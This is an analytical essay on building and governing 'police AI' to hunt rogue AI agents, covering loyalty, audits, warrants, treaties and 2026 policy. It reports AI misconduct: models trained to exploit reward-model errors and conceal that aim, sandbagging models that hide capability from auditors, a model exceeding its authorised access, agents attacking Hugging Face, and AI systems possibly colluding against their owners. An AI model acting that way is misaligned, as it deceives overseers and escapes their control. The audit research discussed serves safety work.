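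The objection is right that we should know how to make a powerful police AI loyal before deploying it. It is much less convincing as a reason to expect that loyal police would have nothing to do, because one developer's knowledge doesn't make everyone else careful. Criminals would still want AI agents that break the law for them, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect some demand from ordinary people too, since every legal constraint on an agent limits what it can do for its owner. A method for building safe AI might also be expensive, or secret, or arrive after thousands of people had downloaded unsafe models. Human societies have police even though most people would never commit a serious crime.

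The amount of trust required also depends on the job. Suppose the police AI can read the party's network traffic and advise a judge, but can't disable anything. If it is disloyal, it can still lie or keep quiet, but it can't shut down the opposition by itself. People can check for silence fairly easily by planting attacks and counting how many the AI reports. Lies are harder to detect, though a second system with access to the same evidence could catch some of them. A force of such limited systems could start work long before anyone had solved the general problem of building a safe AGI.

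This reply gets weaker as the rogue AI gets faster. A police AI that only advises is not much use against a rogue AI that can copy itself in seconds, but giving the police AI more power makes its loyalty matter more.

### A guard with no aims of its own

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, proposes a more radical answer, which is to build a guard that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The system would try to understand the world without trying to change it, so in principle it would have no goals that could make it disloyal.

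Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an ordinary agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability was above a set limit. If this worked, it would avoid the circularity, because the guard could be very capable without anyone having to give it the right aims.

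Sotala and Yampolskiy listed "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, among the most promising approaches for the medium term, though they also gave an example of a machine that slants its answers. Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent this by training the system so that an answer's effects on the world never count in that answer's favour. Nobody has shown that this would work in a system as capable as a defending AI would need to be. The defending AI would also have to judge whole plans, not just single actions.

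In the minister's case, an honest Scientist AI might report a 3% chance that a rogue AI is on the party's servers. That figure would be extremely useful to a judge, but the minister could ignore it, or set the limit at 2% and claim that the machine had approved. A system with no aims can't refuse an order, so all the loyalty has to come from the people and software that act on its answers.

### Audits for hidden objectives

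O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power. Governments could test agents on cases like the minister's order, but a henchman, or an AI with secret aims of its own, would give the right answer if it recognised the test. An auditor would therefore like to know what the system is aiming at.

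In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can uncover a language model's hidden objective. They gave a model such an objective and challenged other researchers to find it. During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors, even when this made the answers worse for users.

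The researchers invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on made-up documents describing the errors, and then trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited the few they had left out of the second step, which suggested that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of tricks. Finally, they trained it not to admit the aim when asked.

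Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. They knew something was wrong with it, but not what. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used a tool that picks out recognisable concepts inside it.

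This is encouraging, but it also shows that auditors of a police AI need more than a chat window. A parliament that buys a police AI but can't look inside it or see its training data would be in the position of the losing team. The three winning teams also had an advantage they might not have in a real case, because the training data contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting. There might be no such documents if an objective emerged by accident or a minister's staff had deleted the evidence.

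Later work has tried to automate the audits. In July 2025 Anthropic described an AI agent that investigated the same model and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. The agents could work in parallel and at any hour, but they did much worse than the human teams with full access.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that 5% of the police AIs for sale have a hidden objective, and that an audit never flags an honest one. If the audit finds 75% of hidden objectives, a police AI that passes still has a 1.3% chance of having one. With a detection rate of 42%, the chance is 3.0%, and with 13% it is 4.4%, so passing the weakest audit barely lowers the risk from the original 5%. The 5% is invented, and results from one model are weak evidence of detection rates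 for others. The calculation also assumes that every hidden objective is equally easy to find, although the most worrying are those that somebody has worked to hide.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of deception, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is. One team trained models to do this, and another tried to identify them but couldn't reliably distinguish them from models that were actually weak. A police AI that could hide its ability this way might pass an inspection meant for a much less powerful system.

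*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. How hard a model was to audit depended a lot on how its makers had trained it, and models with extra training not to confess were harder. A tool that worked well by itself didn't always help an AI auditor that had to decide when to use it. These results make it less likely that a single good detector would work everywhere.

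In all these experiments, researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the behaviour. When an auditor finds nothing in a real police AI, there is no known answer to check that result against.

### Staying within scope

An AI can also fail at policing other AIs without having a hidden objective. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits on what it was authorised to do and which systems it could access.

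For most products, staying within authorized scope is one safety requirement among several. For a police AI, it is nearly all that loyalty means. Police AIs and the hostile AIs they chase both break into computers, but the police have permission to enter particular machines for a particular purpose. A police AI that goes further becomes the overstepping kind of hostile AI. For example, an overeager one might reason that because the party's servers communicate with the party's bank, it should search the bank's systems too.

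A capable police AI would also face this temptation constantly, because investigators keep learning of new machines and passwords, and the next useful clue is often just outside what the warrant covers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for much the same reason.

It is easier to test whether an AI stays within its scope than whether it has hidden aims, because an examiner can write down the limits and watch whether the AI crosses them. Showing that it does so reliably still takes many tests. An AI that oversteps once in a thousand operations, on average, has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without overstepping. If it then performed a thousand operations a day, it would overstep about once a day. The tests would also have to resemble real cases closely enough that the AI behaved the same way in both.

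OpenAI's decision is some evidence that such tests can work, since they found the fault before the public got the model. It also suggests that suitable police AI may be in short supply, because even after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could not get its newest model to stay reliably within its scope by the planned date. The force might have to use an older model that keeps to its limits better, and accept a smaller lead over the AI it hunts.

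### Using AI to make AI loyal

Finding a fault is only useful if somebody can repair it. In August 2026 a study reported that AI systems working as researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, which are cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intended.

This is relevant to the circularity objection because it suggests that AI can help people make AI trustworthy before that work is finished. A shortage of human researchers may delay the work less than Sotala and Yampolskiy had reason to expect in 2015. A police force might use such systems to repair an agent that kept exceeding its warrants, then test the repaired version in the ordinary way.

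Mitigating a failure means making it rarer or less harmful, which may leave some of it in place. Any researcher also has to notice a failure before working on it, so ten successful repairs don't show that AI can find a hidden loyalty that nobody suspects. Training that removes the visible signs of a bad aim could also leave the aim intact, which would make the next audit harder.

An AI that retrains police AIs also needs oversight, because it is well placed to corrupt them and may share their blind spots. People could limit this danger by having it propose changes for a different system to test and a person to approve. This would be slower, but training is one of the few parts of AI policing that doesn't require an answer within seconds.

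### Whether people may bind such a mind

Every method so far treats the police AI as something to adjust until it serves people. Towards the end of his 2007 talk, Hughes questioned whether people should "shackle" robots so that they always put human interests before their own. He asked whether that is how people want to treat other sentient minds, meaning minds that can have experiences such as suffering.

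He thought people should treat robot minds as they treat human ones, so he tested the idea of rewriting a machine's motives by applying it to humans. If it is acceptable to rewrite a machine's motives because they are dangerous, then perhaps the state should also force every racist through re-education until they stop being racist. Most people would call that thought policing. An audit for hidden objectives is uncomfortable from this point of view because it means searching a mind for opinions it has chosen not to reveal.

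The comparison isn't exact, because a racist already has a character that the state would be overriding, whereas a developer who trains a police AI to care about the law is forming a new one. Parents do something similar when they raise a child to be honest, and nobody thinks that child is in shackles. Hughes saw this connection and referred his audience to Bostrom's principles for creating artificial minds ethically, which he took to require a commitment to making a mind that can flourish. On that view, it would be wrong to build a mind that can never exceed an IQ of 120, though Hughes was less sure that people had to let it reach 120 million.

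But parents don't bring up a child to work for a single employer, and a human police officer can resign. A police AI whose makers ensured it would never want to resign may be content. Reasonable people disagree about whether its contentment makes this arrangement acceptable, and the answer doesn't depend on how well the AI does its job.

O'Keefe and colleagues run into the same problem from the legal side. Their law-following agents have duties but need not have rights, and the earlier examples they found of people in that position were slaves. They reject slavery as a model and mention it only for completeness. They also doubt that a society could withhold rights from AI agents forever once it had come to depend on them. Hughes proposed in the abstract of his talk that machine minds able to understand and obey the obligations of a democracy should have the right to own property and vote.

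Letting a police AI vote would be awkward because it might exist in ten thousand copies and have strong views about the police budget. It could also vote on the law it was supposed to follow, as could the officers it worked with.

The easiest way to avoid wronging a police AI is to use one that isn't sentient. Bengio's guard has no aims, so it would have no wishes to frustrate, but that doesn't prove it has no experiences. Nobody has a reliable test for sentience in a machine. A developer who trains a police AI never to complain about its work removes one of the few ways people might have learned that they were wronging it.

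## Who commands a police AI

A police AI that obeys the law needs a law that gives it powers, and officials with the authority to order it to use them. In the example of the minister's order, the country already had both, and only one government was involved. An agent that copies itself across the internet will soon reach machines outside the jurisdiction of that government's judges.

### The powers it would need

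To find a hostile agent, a police AI has to read records on other people's machines. An owner can agree to this within minutes. If the owner refuses or doesn't answer, the police normally need a warrant, which may take a few hours when a judge is on call and a day or more otherwise. The main check afterwards is the trial, where a defence lawyer can challenge the search. But rogue AI has no operator to put on trial, so an illegal search for it might never come before a court. A law on police AI should therefore require the records of every search to go to a judge or an independent inspector, even if nobody complains.

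Disabling a program can do more harm than reading records, especially if the damage can't be undone. Cutting a server off from the internet for a day costs its owner some business, while wiping it may destroy the only copy of some data. A sensible law might let the police AI isolate a server immediately, require a duty officer to confirm the decision within an hour, and leave wiping to a judge. The law would also need to make a public body compensate owners for mistakes.

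In April 2021 a federal court in Texas approved something similar. It let the FBI enter hundreds of privately owned mail servers in the United States, without first asking the owners, and delete back doors that hackers had left there. The order was narrow, and the FBI did not repair the flaws that had let the hackers in. The order came about six weeks after Microsoft announced those flaws, which would be far too late to stop a fast AI agent.

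A warrant like that has no force abroad. Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, police may read data in another member country without asking its government only if the data is public or somebody entitled to disclose it agrees. The treaty gives them no right to delete a program there. They can ask the other country's police to do it, but formal requests between governments often take months. Police do better when they prepare together. In January 2021, forces from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a large botnet, and later used its own update system to remove it from infected computers. Joint operations are harder to review, because the owner of a damaged machine may have to complain about a foreign police force that the local courts can't question.

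### One hour, three countries

Suppose a rogue agent starts on a rented server at noon. By one o'clock it is on 300 servers, a hundred each in Germany, Brazil and Japan, and the number of copies then doubles every hour. A police AI detects all 300 at one o'clock, but getting a warrant takes a day in each country. At this rate, the agent would run out of machines to break into long before any judge issued a warrant. These figures are invented, and a large model that needs expensive hardware might spread more slowly.

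Judges could save time by approving some actions before an attack. For example, they could allow the police AI to isolate any server for 24 hours if two different monitors find the agent running on it. The police AI could then act within minutes, but only in countries that had passed a law allowing this. However, a warrant that names no particular machine resembles the general warrants that English courts rejected in the 1760s, which let officers search almost anyone they liked. The test for isolating a server would therefore have to be precise enough for a judge to check whether the police AI had followed it.

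The police could also act first and go to a judge afterwards. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows this for some kinds of official hacking. In an urgent case a warrant can take effect immediately, and a judge has until the end of the third working day to approve or refuse it. This suits attacks that nobody foresaw, which an advance warrant might not cover. But a judge can't restore files that the police have wiped, and may hesitate to condemn an operation that seems to have worked. Reviewing all 300 servers at half an hour each would also take 150 hours, so judges would probably check a sample.

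Or the police AI could act only on networks whose owners had agreed in advance. A contract can give this permission without a new law, and it works across borders. Suppose the owners of 80% of the infected servers have signed one. The table shows how long each arrangement would hold the agent back if isolating a server takes no time.

| Authority | Servers isolated | Time until the agent is back on 300 |
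|---|---:|---:|
| A separate warrant for each server | 0 | None |
| Action first and review later, in Germany only | 100 | 35 minutes |
| Advance authorisation in Germany and Brazil | 200 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Consenting networks in all three countries | 240 | 2 hours 19 minutes |

Even if the police AI missed only one server, the agent would be back on 300 servers in a little over eight hours. The figures somewhat overstate the harm from networks that refuse consent, because the consenting networks would keep the agent out and it would eventually run short of other machines. But they still show why a single country that doesn't take part can undo most of the others' work.

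Combining the arrangements seems the best of the options, with a judge reviewing the whole operation afterwards. If the police AI isolated the 240 servers on consenting networks and used advance authorisation for the remaining servers in Germany and Brazil, only 20 servers, in Japan, would be left. The agent would then need nearly four hours to recover, long enough for a German officer to telephone Tokyo, provided somebody there can answer and has the authority to act.

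### Licences and treaty inspectors

In the abstract of his 2007 talk, Hughes proposed that minds should need a licence before exercising abilities as dangerous as weapons or motor vehicles. Accountable democratic governments would have to control more dangerous abilities, which he compared to bombs. In the talk itself, he added that if only governments should own nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own superintelligent machines above a certain level.

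A hunter/killer AI that can break into almost any computer surely belongs in the same category as bombs. But private companies own the most capable models of 2026, so a government that followed Hughes's rule would have to build its own model, take over a company's, or let a company keep its model while the government controls when anyone may use it.

Licensing does little to stop criminals directly, because they won't apply for a licence, but it could help the police by making consent a condition of doing business. If a country licensed large cloud companies only when they agreed to let the police isolate servers, well over 80% of the country's servers might be on consenting networks. Hughes also mentioned the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which about 40 countries restrict exports of weapons, supercomputers and some software. It shows that governments can agree on rules for dangerous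 software, although export controls don't authorise anyone to pursue a program that has escaped.

Another difficulty with a treaty between rivals is that neither wants the other's inspectors in its data centres, because an inspector with enough access to detect a forbidden project can also steal a legal one. Carl Shulman, who has written about arms control for AI, suggested using AI inspectors that could report only violations. Both countries might examine the inspector beforehand, run it on sealed computers, and allow it to send one yes-or-no answer a day. A year of such answers is 365 bits, or about 46 bytes, far too little to smuggle out a model.

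The same restriction makes the reports hard to use. If the inspector answers "yes", the accused country will say that the inspector is faulty, and the accuser will have no evidence to show anyone else. The treaty would therefore need a next step, such as a visit by human inspectors from a neutral country. The host also physically controls the computer, so it might feed the inspector false records. And each country has to believe that the inspector is loyal to the treaty and not secretly to the other side, but auditors can't yet establish this reliably. Still, this is an attractive job for an early police AI because it requires no power to disable anything.

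### Who could give the orders

A developer can act fastest against its own model on its own servers, because it needs no warrant and holds the records. But it may be slow to recognise its own fault, as OpenAI was before the attack on Hugging Face, and it has a commercial reason to play down what it finds. It also has no authority to act against copies on anyone else's servers.

A state is the best commander of a police AI within its own borders, because its courts can authorise the AI and, in a democracy, voters can remove the people who misuse it. Abroad, its police AI is legally an intruder. A powerful state might send one anyway in an emergency, and other states would have to decide very quickly whether they were being helped or attacked.

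A few willing countries could agree in advance to let one another's police isolate servers, without waiting for others to join. In his 2023 essay "AI and Catastrophic Risk", Bengio proposed that several countries support a network of public, non-profit laboratories to prepare defences against rogue AI. He preferred a network partly because a single laboratory could fail or come under the control of people who wanted to use its work for themselves.

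Several laboratories can check one another's results, and different designs would help them avoid shared blind spots. The network would also give member states a source of defensive AI that no company controlled. But each laboratory is another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model. A laboratory can also prepare a defence without having authority to use it, so Bengio's network would build and store an international force's defences more than it would command the force.

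An international body with almost every country as a member could act in Germany, Brazil and Japan at once. Hughes's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and it has inspectors, not an army. A similar body for AI would need both the United States and China to join, which looks unlikely soon. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

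A group of willing states is therefore the most realistic commander for cross-border work, with each country's courts keeping authority over its own territory. Such a group would leave gaps, as Japan did in the example.

### Policing by threat of sabotage

States that can't agree on a commander may instead police one another by threatening sabotage, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later became head of AI at Meta. They expect that if one state tries to build superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and finally bomb its data centres. Fear of sabotage should deter every state from trying. The three call this arrangement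 "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' position.

The threat to attack a rival's data centres is believable to the extent that they are large, fragile and easy to find. It also needs no shared institution. But a state has to detect the rival's project in time and judge correctly how close it is to success, and a mistake could start a war. The threat works best against a government that has a lot to lose and runs its project in a large data centre, and it is no help against an AI agent that has already escaped from one.

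It could even make such an agent more dangerous, because two rivals who both expect sabotage are each likely to treat an unexplained intrusion as the start of it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, writes that if an agent like OpenAI's got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A police AI that crossed the border to chase the agent would look just as suspicious, so rivals who rely on threats especially need to tell each other when software has escaped.

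### Leaders who would misuse it

A commander can also turn a police AI against the public. In its ordinary work, the AI searches computers, tracks people's accounts and shuts down servers, all of which would be very useful to someone planning a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, explains why AI could make coups easier, even in established democracies.

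Its central argument is that people who seize power have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can leak the plan. If a plot needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI replace them, and the copies have the same 5% chance but all decide the same way, the chance is 95%. Real officers influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but replacing them with copies of a single system still removes many separate chances for somebody to object.

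Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade or attack. Or somebody could give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve the institution but would serve that person when it mattered. If a company uses an AI with a secret loyalty to build its next model, the AI might train the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually into every police AI the company sells.

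They recommend that developers and governments adopt clear rules against AI helping with a coup, and back them with technical safeguards that even senior staff can't quietly remove. Outside experts should audit models for secret loyalties. Companies should be open about what their models can do and how people use them, and should give several independent groups access to the most powerful abilities. Governments should avoid relying on one supplier for military AI.

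These are good recommendations, but all of them are harder to follow with a police AI. Auditors do much better with access to the training data, which a company may refuse to share. Disclosing how a police AI detects hostile agents helps those agents evade detection. A country could reduce this problem by giving the secret details to a small committee that includes the opposition, while publishing the rules and the number of times the police have used each power.

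Dividing authority over the police AI is probably more important. One office could run the AI, another could hold the key it needs to wipe a machine, and a court could receive a log that neither office can edit. A plotter would then have to control all three. Each extra key adds delay, so the AI should need a second key only for actions that nobody can undo. In the three-country example, the police AI could isolate all 300 servers with one key but would still need two to wipe any of them.

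### Dependence on the supplier

An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that even an honest government might not really command its police AI if it can't manage without the company that supplies it. In the essay's analogy, people will need AI to protect them from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Companies already need AI to find and repair software flaws quickly enough. Auditors may need it to catch fraud, and eventually every army will need it against other armies' AI.

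The leading companies are only months apart, so a government can still choose between suppliers. The essay argues that this could change if AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which is AISI's figure, a model with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rival can. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, it could handle tasks about 90 times as long. No other company's AI might then be able to check the leader's, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Claude is Anthropic's model, but the same would be true of any leading company's.

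A company in that position could train its AI to obey its chief executive instead of the government that bought it. It could also refuse to sell the AI and keep the advantage for itself. The essay adds a worse possibility, in which the AI systems that defend the United States and China turn against their owners and cooperate to disempower both governments.

All this would require a very fast and lasting acceleration, which nobody has yet seen. Defenders already depend on AI suppliers to a lesser degree, though, as when the closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation. The suppliers meant no harm, but their rules determined which tools a victim could use in an emergency.

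Planned Obsolescence suggests two remedies. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a secret advantage. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, as in proposals for law-following AI, and have internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. Both remedies need a third party to check that companies comply.

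The requirement to sell conflicts with Hughes's licensing, because a company shouldn't sell everyone a model that can hunt rogue AI through other people's computers. Selling it only to governments and approved defenders would keep some of the benefit, though governments could abuse it. A contract might also let the government run a copy on its own computers if the company withdrew the service. That would protect the government from a sudden refusal, but it wouldn't reveal whether the copy had a secret loyalty.

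A police force could also buy AI from several companies, which fits Forethought's advice. But Planned Obsolescence points out that companies in a close race have less time to make their models safe. The force could limit this risk by using a slightly older model from a second company to check the newest one, instead of demanding that every supplier be equally advanced.

### What governments had built by December 2026

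The new US Super Intelligence Force has few powers. President Trump created it in October 2026, naming it with his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and recommend better ways to respond "under existing authorities", which means without new powers. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordination and notes that the government isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator.

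The Justice Department followed with its own task force, which includes the FBI and so is closer to policing. It coordinates investigations and recommends which cases to pursue, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its founding memorandum names foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. These are all people or organisations run by people, so the task force's remit fits a thief with an AI agent much better than an AI agent that nobody controls. Bracewell also expects the task force's notification system to slow investigations.

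Between countries, the main development is a planned line for reporting incidents. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up what both governments called a "bilateral communication channel", in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries were still developing it on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The Straits Times quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks how the text will define an incident and who will sit at each end of the line. Both questions matter. If a clerk answers and has to wake a minister, the delay could use up most of the four hours in the example.

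Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement included this. The agreement would apply to weapons, and a police AI that belongs to a civilian force might fall outside it.

Lawmakers have proposed stronger powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, roughly fifteen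 times the daily revenue of a system earning $500 million a year.

The bill has several gaps. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it excludes incidents in structured tests and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A new model would also have earned nothing in the previous year, so the revenue rule could exclude the most capable system until a newer one surpassed it. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, while the agent in the example reached three countries in one hour. In late November the bill was still in committee.

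California's proposal is closer to what the three-country case requires, because it lets officials act first and face review afterwards, with fairly good limits. Governor Newsom ordered a review in September, and State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives as one reason that AI agents had worked together to defeat companies' security. Under the plan in the resulting November report, officials with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe could order a halt that took effect immediately, while the developer challenged it in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

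Al Bayan's *California moves to take the AI off switch from the companies*, an Arabic newspaper report, describes a plan under which the developer would normally act first and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. Companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud suppliers, and independent experts would test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Companies would have 48 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The plan's drafters admit that it would be hard to disable models already running on independent servers, which is the problem that would call for a police AI.

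None of this is law yet, and California has no such power today. If passed, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states, including California, from adding new audit and incident-reporting duties for AI developers, although one of its sponsors has since described a version that keeps stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further, with a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he will revive his bill in January.

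The European Union already has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. But such an order binds the company that supplies the model, and it can't remove a copy from a stolen server.

If the agent in the example had appeared in December 2026, its developer could have shut down any copies on its own machines, and the police in each country could have applied for warrants. The Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department's task force and the US-China channel would not have given anyone new power to search the 300 servers, isolate them or follow the agent across a border, and none of the three has the authority to send a police AI after it.
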